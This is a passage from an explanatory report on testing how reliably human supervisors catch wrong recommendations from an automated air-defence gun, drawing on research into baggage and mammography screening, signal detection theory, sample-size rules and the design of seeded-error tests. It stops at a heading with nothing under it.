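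Repeated errors don't always put people on guard. In the gauge experiments, the better constant routine failed 24 times in two hours, and people went on missing most of the failures. Failures they hadn't noticed gave them little reason to become suspicious. Testers could therefore stay silent when a crew misses a seeded error, so that the crew is in nearly the same state when the next one occurs. This may be hard to arrange in a realistic exercise, because someone usually asks about the outcome. It also won't work if the crew catches the first error, since they will already know about it.

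More people missed Molloy and Parasuraman's late failures than their early ones, so an exercise that puts the first error in the first five minutes will probably overstate how well the crew catches errors. Testers would do better to wait until the crew has seen several hours of correct labels, and to vary the timing between crews so that one can't tell the next when to expect the error. Crews in a test may also suspect a trick from the start, which would make even their first result somewhat too good.

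This makes first errors hard to study, because each crew can meet only one, however long the exercise lasts. Showing one crew ten errors requires few extra resources, but it still provides only one observation of an unsuspecting crew, so ten such observations require ten crews.

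## Airport baggage screening: rare targets, and artificial ones inserted to test the screener

Airports, like testers of supervised weapons, need to measure how well people detect something that rarely appears. Trained screeners usually spend only a few seconds on each X-ray image of a passenger's bag, and almost none of the images contain a gun or a bomb. Real threats are too rare to show which screeners would miss them, so many airports routinely use X-ray systems that insert pictures of weapons into the images and record which screeners notice them. The share of inserted threats that a screener finds, called the hit rate, is a catch rate measured on the job.

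### People miss rare targets more often

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for a tool in cluttered displays of overlapping, see-through photographs. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, but 30% when only one display in 100 did. Psychologists call this rise in misses when targets are rare the prevalence effect.

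Training does not remove the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, tested 125 newly trained American screeners, who found a larger share of the threats when threats were common. They also did better just after a burst of searches that included many threats.

A study of breast-cancer screening may be more useful to a weapon's testers, because it measured experts during their ordinary work. Over nine months, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal workload, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers, according to HealthManagement.org's *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. When radiologists looked at the same images in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. A tester who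 had run only the second session would have reported a catch rate of 88% instead of 70%. (Neither figure is the hospital's overall rate, because the researchers picked the cases for the study, as Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* points out.)

The number of events also matters in monitoring tasks. In a simulation of security cameras, volunteers missed about 45% of threats when there were two in two hours, and 25% when there were 25 in the same period, according to FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013). The Army Research Laboratory supported the study.

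Most experiments use targets that appear in at least 1% or 2% of trials, because testing rarer ones takes an enormous number of trials. A phone game about baggage screening had enough players to test rarer targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92% of the forbidden items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players had seen the rarest items less often, so some may not have known what to look for.

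The game also shows why a single figure for error prevalence can mislead. The airfield gun's labels might be wrong 1% of the time overall, while only one label in 10,000 is wrong because a friendly helicopter has a dead transponder. The supervisor's chance of catching that error may depend on how rare that kind of error is.

### Criterion and sensitivity

Signal detection theory separates two reasons for missing a target. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell targets from everything else. The criterion is how much evidence the person wants before saying "target".

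Suppose the gun's supervisor forms an impression of how suspicious each label looks. On an invented scale, correct labels average 0 and wrong ones average 2, and each group follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A supervisor who vetoes everything above 1 stops 84% of the wrong labels and 16% of the correct ones. If the supervisor starts to require more evidence and vetoes only above 2, the catch rate falls to 50% and the false-alarm rate to about 2%, even though the supervisor can tell wrong labels from correct ones as well as before.

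Both quantities follow from the two rates:

- sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)
- criterion: *c* = −½ [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

Here *z* converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so *z*(84%) is about 1 and *z*(50%) is 0. A higher *c* means the person says "target" less readily.

*Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) gives the rates needed for this calculation. Its volunteers also looked for tools, this time among pictures of toys, fruit, clothes and birds. The last two columns below are calculated from the average rates of the ten volunteers who did the standard version.

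| Displays with a tool | Tools missed | False alarms | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 10% | 0.70% | 3.74 | 0.59 |
| **10%** | 19% | 0.22% | 3.73 | 0.99 |
| **2%** | 31% | 0.06% | 3.73 | 1.37 |

Misses tripled, but sensitivity barely changed. The sensitivity values match so closely partly by luck, since the whole table contains only about 17 false alarms, but the pattern is typical. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity moved the criterion by an average of 1.8 standard deviations and had no reliable effect on sensitivity. The criterion shifted about as much for professionals as for novices.

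The true shift may be smaller than 1.8. Small studies tended to report the largest effects, which suggests that some small studies with weak results went unpublished. Caruso and colleagues could also get usable data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons.

A higher criterion isn't foolish in itself. In the gun example, the threshold that keeps the total cost of mistakes lowest is

threshold = 1 + ½ ln [ (1 − *p*)/*p* × (cost of a wrong veto ÷ cost of a missed error) ]

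where *p* is the error prevalence. If half the labels are wrong and both mistakes cost the same, the best threshold is 1. If 1% are wrong, it rises to 3.3, and the supervisor should let about 90% of the errors through. But if a missed error is 99 times as bad as a wrong veto, the best threshold is 1 again. The danger is that people adjust to the rarity without adjusting enough to the cost, and Scientific American describes this adjustment as something over which people have surprisingly little voluntary control. A briefing that tells the crew to stay alert for rare errors probably won't be enough.

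Recording both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate helps testers work out why a crew misses more bad labels during a long shift. If both rates fall, the crew has probably become more reluctant to veto. If the catch rate falls while the false-alarm rate stays level or rises, the crew has become worse at telling good labels from bad ones and needs a better display or more sleep.

People also give up looking sooner when targets are rare. The review *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes evidence that people then look directly at fewer objects in each image. The equivalent on the gun would be a supervisor who reads the label but no longer checks the height or heading.

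### Are the misses only hasty answers?

Fleck and Mitroff doubted that people miss rare targets because they fail to see them. Someone who has pressed "no target" several hundred times in a row may press it again out of habit and notice the tool a moment too late. To test this, they gave another ten volunteers a key that reversed their previous answer. When 2% of displays held a tool, these volunteers missed 27% of the tools at first, but only 10% after corrections.

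Volunteers with the key still missed 4% of the common tools and 10% of the rare ones. This difference was not statistically significant, but ten people are too few to rule out a real one. The data are therefore too weak to support the study's conclusion that prevalence does not influence errors when people can correct them.

Other evidence suggests that haste is only part of the explanation. In later experiments with realistic X-ray images of luggage, the prevalence effect persisted even when people could correct their last answer. Wolfe and Van Wert also tested the reverse case, with threats in 98% of bags. According to an abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (2010), people became much slower to say that a bag was safe and raised more false alarms, but they did not rush to press "target", as would be expected if habit were the full explanation.

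Researchers have also asked people to look for two kinds of target, one common and one rare. The common target keeps people from answering "no" out of habit, so *Relative Prevalence* treats this design as a way to remove that habit from the comparison. People still tend to miss the rarer target, according to a guide by CREST, a British centre for research on security threats.

The dispute matters for weapons because supervisors who notice an error just after approving it need more time, or a way to abort, while those who never notice it need better information. An approver who presses "yes" hundreds of times a day could easily acquire the habit that Fleck and Mitroff describe, while a monitor, who normally presses nothing, may be less prone to it. A late veto still counts as a miss, but testers should log it separately and record how many seconds late it was. Patriot crews, for example, can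 abort a missile in flight, so some late vetoes could still save an aircraft.

### How Threat Image Projection works

Threat Image Projection (TIP) tests screeners while they work. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes the common version. The software takes a recorded X-ray of a gun, knife or bomb from a library and selects a passenger's bag at random. It then chooses a position and angle for the weapon and merges the two images, adjusting the weapon's colour and brightness to suit whatever overlaps it.

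The screener doesn't know which bags contain an inserted threat, but gets feedback on those that do. In 2010, an anonymous commenter on Schneier on Security wrote that American screeners click on anything suspicious, and that if it is a test image, the machine highlights the fake so that they can check the bag for a real weapon as well.

Airports use TIP partly to improve detection, because it shows screeners threat images more often, and partly to decide which screeners need help. Under European Union rules, screeners at many airports must retrain and pass a test before returning to work if their hit rate falls below a minimum.

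Caruso and colleagues found that the prevalence effect was larger when experimenters told people after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that no target was present. TIP feedback, however, concerns only the inserted threats, so it should remind screeners that threats exist. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe's group to reduce the prevalence effect. Only a burst of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also raised false alarms, as one would expect if it moved the criterion.

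Inserting artificial targets may therefore be better for measuring people's performance than for improving it. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that it gave no better sensitivity than having two people check each image. This limitation matters little to weapon testers, who mainly want to measure performance.

### How much a hit rate of 88% means

Riz à Porta and colleagues found that screeners at a European airport detected 88% of the inserted threats, and they cite earlier studies with hit rates of about 80% and about 90%. The hit rate depends heavily on the images used, since some fictional threats are far harder to recognise than others. Two airports with equally good screeners could therefore report different hit rates if one used a harder set of images.

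The inserted images also do not always look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 images into which the software had inserted a threat during normal work at the airport.

| Screeners' verdict | All images | Threat in a bag or suitcase | Threat among loose items in a tray |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Visible artefact** | 24% | 7% | 45% |
| **Unrealistic scenario** | 26% | 3% | 56% |
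| **Either** | 34% | 8% | 65% |

An artefact might be a gun that passes through the heel of a shoe, or a bomb that floats at 45 degrees above a laptop. An unrealistic scenario may have a flawless image but show something no terrorist would do, such as leave a gun on top of a small purse. Screeners can learn to look for these signs instead of weapons, which would raise their scores without improving security.

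The artefacts probably inflate the hit rate, but only to a limited extent. Even if screeners found all of the 34% of images that looked unrealistic, they would still have had to find about 82% of the realistic ones to reach 88% overall. However, screeners could rate only the flaws they noticed. They also seldom see a real bomb, so they may not know what a realistic one looks like.

Another problem with an ageing library is that screeners can memorise it. Each fictional threat appeared about 376 times a year at this airport. If 300 screeners shared those appearances, each would see a given picture about once a year and might well forget it. If 30 shared them, each would see it about once a month, and long-serving staff could come to recognise it. An old library also can't test whether screeners would recognise a new kind of weapon.

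In covert tests, testers try to carry real objects through a checkpoint. Live Science's *Mental Bias Puts Airport Security at Risk, and This Tech Could Help* reports that American screeners failed to stop 95% of the dangerous items in a 2015 test by the Department of Homeland Security. TIP looks worthless when this 5% catch rate is compared with the European hit rate of 88%.

The two figures come from different countries, though, and measure different things. A TIP score measures how well one person does one task, while a covert test shows whether the whole checkpoint works, and the tester can carry an item on the body, where no baggage screener will see it. Riz à Porta and colleagues think TIP overestimates how many real threats screeners find but is still good for comparing screeners, partly because those with high TIP scores also do better in certification tests.

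A weapon needs both kinds of test. False labels on a screen would show how well the supervisor judges them. Flying a friendly aircraft, with its transponder off, towards a battery that is unable to fire would also test the radar, the radio and the procedures for returning aircraft. Patriot's pre-war tests with real aircraft were of the second kind.

### Inserting errors into a weapon's display

In live, virtual and constructive testing, software already puts simulated aircraft on a crew's screens, so it could also insert false tracks and wrong labels like those that misled the Patriot crews.

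Inserting a convincing artificial error into an air-defence system is harder than merging two X-rays. A screener has little information beyond the image, while an air-defence crew may have a second radar, transponder replies, a flight schedule and radio messages. If a false missile appears on the crew's screen but not on the neighbouring battery's, the crew may learn to recognise insertions from that mismatch, just as screeners learn to recognise a bomb that seems to float in the bag. A real error may come with other evidence that seems to support it, such as the Tornado's silent transponder.

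Testers could also make the inserted errors impossible to detect. If every source identifies a friendly helicopter as a hostile drone, the supervisor has no way to spot the mistake, and missing it is not evidence of poor supervision. A fair inserted error has to include whatever clues a crew would have had in reality, such as a track that follows the usual route home. Copying errors that have actually happened may be the safest way to do this. Testers could then mix the inserted errors with recordings of genuine ones and ask experienced operators to tell them apart. If the operators did no better than chance, the inserted errors would be realistic enough.

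One military trial, the US Army's virtual-environment study of trust in armed drones and robots, came close to this by reproducing some errors from earlier events, but its researchers did not publish a catch rate.

Baggage screeners and the supervisor of the airfield gun work at a similar pace. Fleck and Mitroff cite an average of three to five seconds for inspecting a bag, and the supervisor has about that long for each object when two or three arrive together. However, a baggage image stays put until the screener moves on, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes of screening tasks in general, and a screener in doubt can have the bag searched. The gun's supervisor has a deadline and a picture that keeps changing. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue*, a study of searching for explosives, describes the effect of expectations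 about rarity under speed and stress as underexplored, so the laboratory figures may be too high or too low for a gun crew.

Raised prevalence is a bigger problem for weapons than for airports. An airport can run TIP all year, so the hit rate measures screeners under their normal working conditions. They are as alert for a real bomb as for the fakes, provided the fakes are convincing, which CREST doubts is always the case. A weapon's testers insert errors for a few days and then leave. The crew then goes back to a system that is nearly always right, and probably catches a smaller share of its errors than it did during the test.

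As a remedy, the mammography study suggests inserting errors slowly enough that they stay rare, but it took nine months to get through 100 cases. An operational test is usually much shorter, so testers have to choose between a realistic error rate and enough errors to calculate meaningful results. The next section gives the numbers for a worked test plan.

### Preventing a live shot

If an airport screener misses a fake bomb inserted into an X-ray image, no one is harmed, because the bag never contained a bomb. But if testers insert a false label into the display of a loaded weapon system and the supervisor misses it, the weapon could kill people. Testers must therefore make sure that the weapon cannot fire, whatever the crew does.

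An empty or disconnected launcher is safer than one held back by a switch or a software mode, because no order can make it fire. The failure of Patriot's standby arrangement in 2003 showed that a switch or a software mode is not enough.

Simulated data can also reach live systems unexpectedly. In November 1979 a simulated Soviet missile attack appeared on the live warning displays at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence command. Fighters took off, but officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no attack. An artificial track that spread from a test battery to a loaded one could cause a similar false alarm on a smaller scale. Testers would have to keep the test network separate from units with live weapons, mark each artificial track in the data but not on the crew's screen, and have someone ready to remove all the artificial ones if a real emergency arose.

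These precautions make the test less realistic. A crew that knows its launcher is empty has less to fear from either kind of mistake, and may veto more or less readily than it would in war. Seeding errors on a loaded weapon in service, as airports do with TIP, would add another danger even if the software could reliably block shots at false tracks, because a crew that has seen dozens of artificial missiles may take a real one for another test. A screener can click on the image of a gun to find out whether it is artificial, but the supervisor of the airfield gun might spend most of the ten seconds trying to decide whether a missile is real.

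## A worked test plan for measuring a supervisor's catch rate

Weapon testers usually have a few weeks, a few crews and a fixed budget. Suppose, as an invented example, that they want to know whether supervisors catch at least 90% of the airfield gun's errors. The gun's software makes one wrong recommendation in 500, an error prevalence of 0.2%. The testers can run 40 missions, each a watch at the screen with 25 recommendations, for a total of 1,000 recommendations.

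### Waiting for errors to happen

On average, the testers will see two errors in 1,000 recommendations, but the number will vary by chance. The probability of seeing none is 0.998^1000, or about 13.5%, so roughly one such test in seven would provide no data on the catch rate. The probability of seeing five or more is about 5%.

Suppose two errors occur and the supervisors catch both. Their measured catch rate is 100%, but supervisors who catch only 22% of errors would also catch both about 5% of the time (0.22 × 0.22). So with the usual 95% confidence, the testers can rule out only catch rates below about 22%.

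### The zero-miss rule

If the true catch rate is *c* and the errors are independent, the chance of catching all *n* of them is *c*^*n*. To demonstrate a given catch rate with a perfect score, testers need enough errors that a supervisor with exactly that rate would rarely catch them all:

*c*^*n* ≤ 0.05

The 0.05 is the risk of passing a supervisor whose catch rate is just below the required rate, *c*. Solving for *n* gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln *c*. For a required catch rate of 90%, this is 28.4, so the test needs 29 errors.

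| Catch rate to demonstrate | Errors needed, with no misses | Recommendations at the natural rate | Missions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **90%** | 29 | 14,500 | 580 |
| **95%** | 59 | 29,500 | 1,180 |
| **99%** | 299 | 149,500 | 5,980 |

The aerospace industry uses this rule to qualify the people who inspect parts for cracks. According to *Data Points*, a column from the standards organisation ASTM, an inspector who finds 29 cracks out of 29 has shown 90% detection with 95% confidence. An inspector who misses one may try 17 more and qualifies by finding them all, for a total of 45 out of 46.

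A test of 46 errors with one miss allowed meets the 5% limit if the testers plan all 46 from the start. Offering the extra 17 only to supervisors who need them gives supervisors two ways to pass, so one whose true catch rate is exactly 90% would qualify 7.2% of the time. This is only slightly more lenient, but testers who kept adding errors whenever a supervisor failed would eventually pass some poor supervisors.

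The zero-miss rule also fails many good crews. A crew that catches 95% of errors has only a 23% chance of catching 29 in a row, and one that catches 99% fails about a quarter of the time. A longer test that allows some misses is fairer. With 89 errors and up to four misses allowed, a crew that catches 90% still passes only 5% of the time, while one that catches 98% passes 97% of the time.

### Seeding the errors

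The testers have 40 missions, and waiting for 29 natural errors would take about 580 missions. They could instead seed 29 errors into the 1,000 recommendations, but that would raise the error rate to 2.9%, over 14 times the natural rate. People tend to catch a larger share of errors when errors are common, so the test would probably overstate the supervisors' catch rate.

*Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), an IDA roadmap for testing autonomous systems, argues that tests need not use realistic rates if analysts put the real rates into their calculations afterwards. This works for a mine detector that finds the same share of mines however many there are, but not for a supervisor, whose catch rate changes with the prevalence of errors. The roadmap addresses part of this problem elsewhere. It says that complacency usually takes time to develop, and recommends a long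 operational test, or at least a long "burn-in" in which the unit gets used to the system before formal testing starts.

Testers have three main ways to get closer to the natural rate:

| Design | Crews | Recommendations | What testers must assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One error per crew, in its fifth mission** | 29 | About 3,600 | Four quiet missions make a crew as trusting as months of service |
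| **100 errors at a prevalence of 10% and 100 at 2%** | 10 or more | 6,000 | They know how the catch rate changes below 2% |
| **Long simulator sessions at the natural rate, with three errors per crew** | 10 | 15,000 | Crews behave in a simulator as they would at the gun |

The first design measures unsuspecting crews, whose performance matters most, but few programs could find 29 crews. The helicopter test had ten pilots. If the testers divided their original 1,000 recommendations among 29 crews, each crew would see only about 34 and would have little experience with the gun before the error appeared.

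The second design depends on extrapolation. Suppose crews catch 95% of errors at a prevalence of 10%, and 88% at 2%. A straight line through those two points predicts a catch rate of 86% at the natural rate of 0.2%. If crews instead become more reluctant to veto by the same amount each time errors become ten times rarer, as signal detection theory might suggest, the prediction is about 70%. Both curves pass exactly through the two measured points. A third seeding rate would help testers choose between them, but would still leave a gap between the tested rates and the natural rate.

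In the third design, if the gun makes a recommendation every two minutes, each crew needs 50 hours in the simulator, a little over six eight-hour shifts. This is expensive but possible, and the design looks like the best of the three for this gun. If a gun erred only once in 10,000 recommendations, each crew would need 1,000 hours to encounter three errors.

Engineers often shorten long tests by running a system faster than real time. In a NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculate how much time this can save when a program must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing in ten hours. If the program receives ten inputs a second and each takes a tenth of a second to test, the test lasts over a million years. If it receives one input a month, the test lasts 16 days at the same testing speed. Testers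 can't speed up a supervisor, and cutting out the quiet minutes between recommendations would remove boredom, which is one reason supervisors miss errors.

### Several errors in one crew

Three errors shown to the same crew are not independent, because a tired or badly trained crew that misses one is more likely to miss the others. The zero-miss rule assumes independent errors, so even if the ten simulator crews catch all 30 of theirs, the rule cannot be used to claim a catch rate of just over 90%.

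Statisticians describe this with a correlation, *ρ*, between results from the same crew. With a catch rate of 90% and a correlation of 0.3, a crew that has missed one error has a 37% chance of missing another, compared with 10% for crews in general. For *n* errors in groups of *m*, the number of independent errors that would be worth as much is approximately

*n* ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

Thirty errors in groups of three count as about 19 independent errors (30 ÷ 1.6). A perfect score on 19 independent errors supports a catch rate of only about 85%. This is an approximation, but a more detailed model with the same correlation gives 87%, which is still below 90%. To reach 90%, the testers would need about 16 crews with three errors each. Showing all 30 errors to a single crew would count as only about three independent errors, because the results would mostly reflect how good that crew was.

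The correlation of 0.3 is invented. Testers would have to estimate it from earlier tests or from differences between crews in this test, though ten crews would give only a rough estimate.

Crack inspectors also vary, and Parker, Koshti and colleagues (2022) say in *Guidebook for the Design and Analysis of a NASA Standard Nondestructive Evaluation* that these differences may matter as much as differences between flaws. They recommend at least ten inspectors, chosen at random from everyone who might do the job, and warn against picking only the best. A 1973 NASA study used five to seven inspectors per method and 420 flaws. By contrast, one data set from a US Air Force program known as "Have Cracks, Will Travel" has 98 inspectors and 52 flaws. The Air Force's approach of using many inspectors and fewer flaws is the better model for a weapon whose crews vary a lot.

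### Easy errors and hard errors

Errors also differ in how easy they are to catch. Suppose 80% of the gun's errors are easy, such as a label of "hostile drone" on a flock of birds, and supervisors catch 98% of them. The other 20% are hard, such as a helicopter with a dead transponder on an unusual route, and supervisors catch 40%. The true catch rate is

0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 40% = 86.4%

Supervisors miss 13.6% of all errors, and nearly nine in ten of the errors they miss are hard. A test with only easy errors would measure a miss rate of 2%, about a seventh of the true figure. These supervisors would have a 56% chance of catching 29 easy errors in a row, but only a 1.4% chance of catching 29 in a row from a realistic mix of easy and hard errors.

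Testers may unintentionally leave out hard errors, because errors that are easy to invent are often easy to spot. Including even a few hard ones would help. If supervisors catch 40% of hard errors, the chance that they catch all five in a test is 1%, so five would very likely reveal at least one miss.

ASTM requires all 29 cracks to be of the same type and size, so a perfect score applies only to that kind of crack. Parker and colleagues describe a better design for mixed difficulty. Inspectors examine perhaps 60 flaws, ranging from ones that almost nobody finds to ones that almost everybody finds, and analysts fit a curve of detection against size. Testers of the gun could similarly vary the strength of the clue, for example by changing how closely a friendly helicopter follows its usual route. But the strength of a clue on a radar screen is harder to measure than the length of a crack,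 because it is partly a matter of judgement.

The mix of errors also affects the estimate of overall risk. If the gun errs once in 500 recommendations and supervisors miss 2% of its errors, multiplying the two rates gives one wrongful shot in 25,000 recommendations. With the true miss rate of 13.6%, the risk is about one in 3,700. This calculation is valid only if testers measured the miss rate on the kinds of errors the gun really makes.

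Butler and Finelli criticise a similar assumption in software engineering, that programs written separately to do the same job will fail independently. They say that experiments with several versions of a program have cast doubt on it, and that testing cannot confirm it when failure rates are very low. The gun and its supervisor can fail together because both depend on the same radar track.

### How many vetoes are right

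Testers can also use the 971 correct recommendations to measure the false-alarm rate, much more precisely than the catch rate. If supervisors wrongly stop 19 of them, the false-alarm rate is 2%, with a margin of about one percentage point either way if the decisions are independent.

Even if supervisors veto 2% of correct recommendations, most vetoes in service would be wrong because errors are so rare. In 10,000 recommendations the gun makes 20 errors, and supervisors with a catch rate of 90% stop 18 of them. They also stop about 200 of the 9,980 correct recommendations, so 18 of roughly 218 vetoes are right, or about one in 12.

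In the seeded test, the same supervisors would stop about 26 errors and 19 correct recommendations, so more than half of their vetoes would be right. That share would be lower in service only because errors are rarer, but a commander who had read just the test result might think the supervisors had become careless.

Porter and colleagues give a similar example of a mine detector that correctly identifies 99% of mined routes and 95% of safe ones. In a test with equal numbers of each, it is right 97% of the time. But when it reports a mine, it is right only 69% of the time if one route in ten is mined, and 17% if one in a hundred is. They advise analysts who don't know the real rate to repeat the calculation for a range of rates. In the gun example, about half the vetoes would be right if the gun erred once in 50 recommendations, and fewer than one in 100 would be if it erred once in 5,000.

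The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.2% for half the vetoes to be right at the natural rate. Supervisors could probably achieve that only by vetoing less readily, which would lower the catch rate, or by having better evidence about each target.

### The last moment to stop

A veto counts only if it comes in time to stop the gun from firing, so testers need to know the deadline for vetoing each recommendation. Suppose supervisors veto 27 of the 29 seeded errors, but four of those vetoes come after the gun would have fired. The supervisors noticed 93% of the errors but stopped only 23 in time, so their catch rate is 79%.

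An average response time can hide this problem. An object travelling at 200 metres a second takes ten seconds to get from 4 kilometres out to 2, while one travelling at 300 takes 6.7 seconds. A supervisor who always needs seven seconds responds in time to the first but too late to the second. Over an equal mix of the two, the average time available is 8.3 seconds, so the supervisor appears fast enough.

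A supervisor's last chance to stop a shot comes slightly before the gun fires, because the veto takes time to reach the gun. If it takes half a second, the testers should subtract that from the firing time to get the deadline for a veto. They should also use one clock for the software, the button and the gun, or measure how far the clocks differ.

An approver who runs out of time lets attackers through, so testers should also record correct recommendations that expired, along with those the approver rejected.

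For some weapons, timing alone may show that a supervisor cannot reliably intervene. If a weapon allows half a second for a veto, testers don't need 29 errors to reach that conclusion. In another IDA paper, *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) warn that machines may sometimes decide too fast, or too far away, for adequate human oversight.

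Recording response times may also let testers use fewer errors. NASA has guidance on demonstrating crack detection with fewer than 29 flaws when inspectors compare an instrument's signal with a threshold, because a measurement carries more information than a yes or no. For the gun, the equivalent measurement would be the number of seconds left when the supervisor vetoes. Fifteen vetoes with at least four seconds left are more reassuring than fifteen that barely arrived in time. But an error that the supervisor never notices has no response time, so this method would help more with slow vetoes than with inattention.

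### Sequential tests

A sequential test has no fixed length. The testers update the evidence after each error and stop when it is strong enough. Roltsch (2025) compares sequential, conventional and Bayesian methods for measuring how often IT systems fail, and weighs the efficiency of each against its risks.

Suppose the testers want to distinguish a crew that catches 98% of errors from one that catches 90%, with a 5% risk of failing the better crew and a 5% risk of passing the worse one. A 98% crew is slightly more likely than a 90% crew to catch any given error, but only a fifth as likely to miss it, so one miss cancels about 19 catches. A crew passes if it catches the first 35 errors and fails if it misses two of the first five. On average, the test would need about 55 errors for a 98% crew and about 40 for a 90% crew, while a test with a fixed number of errors and similar risks would need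 89. A crew that catches only 70% would usually fail within the first ten errors.

Stopping early can shorten the test, but testers must book the range with an end date, and an unlucky crew's result could still be undecided after 89 errors. Someone also has to score each error before the next mission. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and equally difficult, so if the easy ones come first, a crew can pass before it sees a hard one. Before the test starts, testers can set a maximum length to keep it within the booking and mix the error types so that the easy ones don't all come first.

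Purdue University's slide set *Multi Fidelity Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Systems* (2025) extends the idea to choosing between tests. After each result, an algorithm picks either a cheap, crude simulation or a costly, realistic one as the next test, to reduce uncertainty as efficiently as possible. For a supervisor, the cheap test might use a desktop trainer and the costly one might be a live exercise. The method works only if testers know roughly how far results from the cheap tests can differ from real performance.

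### Pooling earlier results

Bayesian methods start with a range of plausible catch rates, called the prior, and narrow it as results arrive. The prior can include earlier evidence. If crews catch all ten seeded errors in a field test, testers who started with no opinion about the catch rate could be 95% sure that it exceeds 76%. Counting an earlier simulator test in which crews caught 18 of 20 would raise the 76% to 81%.

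Pooling is risky when the two tests disagree. Suppose crews caught 95 errors out of 100 in the simulator, but only six out of ten in the field. Pooling them gives a catch rate of about 92%, which hides the poor field result. Yet crews with a true rate of 95% would catch six or fewer out of ten in only about one field test in a thousand. The simulator errors were probably easier, or something about the field made crews miss more. Testers should check that the results are compatible before they pool them, and publish the field result separately.

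The prior can also bias the result toward a pass, because the people who choose it may want the weapon to succeed. One safeguard is to agree on the prior, and on how much each earlier test should count, before anyone sees the new results.

### Simulation

Sparrow and colleagues think statistical sampling won't work for complex autonomous systems. There are too many combinations of inputs, surroundings and internal states to test, and nobody knows how often each will occur in service, so testers can't draw a representative sample. This is a serious objection to the worked plan, which assumes an error rate of one in 500. A war with more friendly helicopters, or a new kind of decoy, could change both that rate and the mix of errors.

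They recommend simulation, tests that combine real and simulated forces, and efficient searches for the conditions in which the system goes wrong. In *Failure Analysis of Autonomous Systems with RL-Guided MCMC Sampling*, Lipkis and Agogino (2025) also say that random sampling is not an effective way to analyse rare failures, and they use machine learning to guide the search.

Such a search could supply the errors for a supervisor test. A computer would run the gun's software through millions of simulated approaches and save the ones the software mislabelled, and testers would then show crews a selection. These would be errors the gun really makes, at least in simulation. But a search for failures finds them far more often than they occur naturally. Analysts can correct for that only if they know how likely each situation is, which brings back the objection of Sparrow and colleagues.

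Porter and colleagues say that simulations of a system intended to have a human supervisor need to include real people, because anyone who could build a valid model of human decisions would already have solved artificial intelligence.

Tests of this size also cannot demonstrate very low risks. To show with 95% confidence that the gun and supervisor together make fewer than one wrongful shot in 5,000 recommendations, testers need about 15,000 recommendations without a wrongful shot. To show a rate below one in a million, they need about three million. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest".

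Software engineers have tried to avoid this problem by tracking how quickly failures decline as they fix bugs, then extending the trend. Butler and Finelli applied the method to six experimental programs. Even if the trend had continued perfectly, reaching the last bug they needed to find would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years of testing. A claim that each round of crew training halves the misses would have a similar weakness, because testers would still have to show that the last few halvings had happened.

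Sparrow and colleagues suggest an "assurance argument" instead, which combines all the available evidence, including design analysis, into a case that the system is dependable. The American armed forces already do this for explosives, which they field after analyses show that the chance of a catastrophic failure is typically below one in a million. But engineers understand the chemistry of explosives much better than they understand how a bored supervisor behaves, so an assurance argument for a supervised gun would still have to include a measured catch rate.

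### Monitoring after fielding

A weapon in service soon produces more data than any test. If 50 guns each make 20 recommendations a day, together they make two errors a day and reach 29 errors in about two weeks. Crews also encounter these errors at the natural rate and in real conditions.

Porter and colleagues want autonomous systems built to record their inputs, decisions and internal states and to send the data securely to testers and developers, because they think people with clipboards could never record enough. They also propose fielding the riskiest systems in stages, much as hospitals train junior doctors. A system would start with its least dangerous task, under close supervision, and record what it would have done in more dangerous ones. The airfield gun might at first fire only at small drones and record which larger aircraft it would have fired at.

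These records would show how often the gun's decisions were wrong, but they would not give a catch rate for larger aircraft, because nobody would be supervising decisions that the gun never carried out. Replaying the records to crews in a simulator could provide that rate.

A bigger problem is finding out which recommendations were wrong. When a supervisor misses an error, the engagement looks ordinary in the log. Suppose supervisors catch 80 errors out of 100, and investigators later discover half of the 20 misses. The recorded catch rate will be 80 out of 90, or 89%, rather than the true 80%, so poor investigation makes the supervisors look better. Vetoes are also hard to judge, because an object that wasn't fired on may fly away before anyone identifies it.

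People may also die while the data accumulate. If supervisors catch 90% of the first 29 errors, the guns will fire at about three objects they should not fire at. That may be acceptable if the objects are birds, but not if one is a helicopter. Monitoring is therefore a poor substitute for testing before fielding, though it is the best way to check whether the test result still holds a year later.

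Finally, guns with the same software tend to fail in the same way. Sparrow and colleagues warn that such failures could happen at the same time across a whole force. Twenty-nine errors in one week might all come from one new decoy, and testers would then learn little about how well supervisors catch other kinds of error.

### What a test report should state

A commander or legislator should be able to find the following in the report on any supervised weapon:

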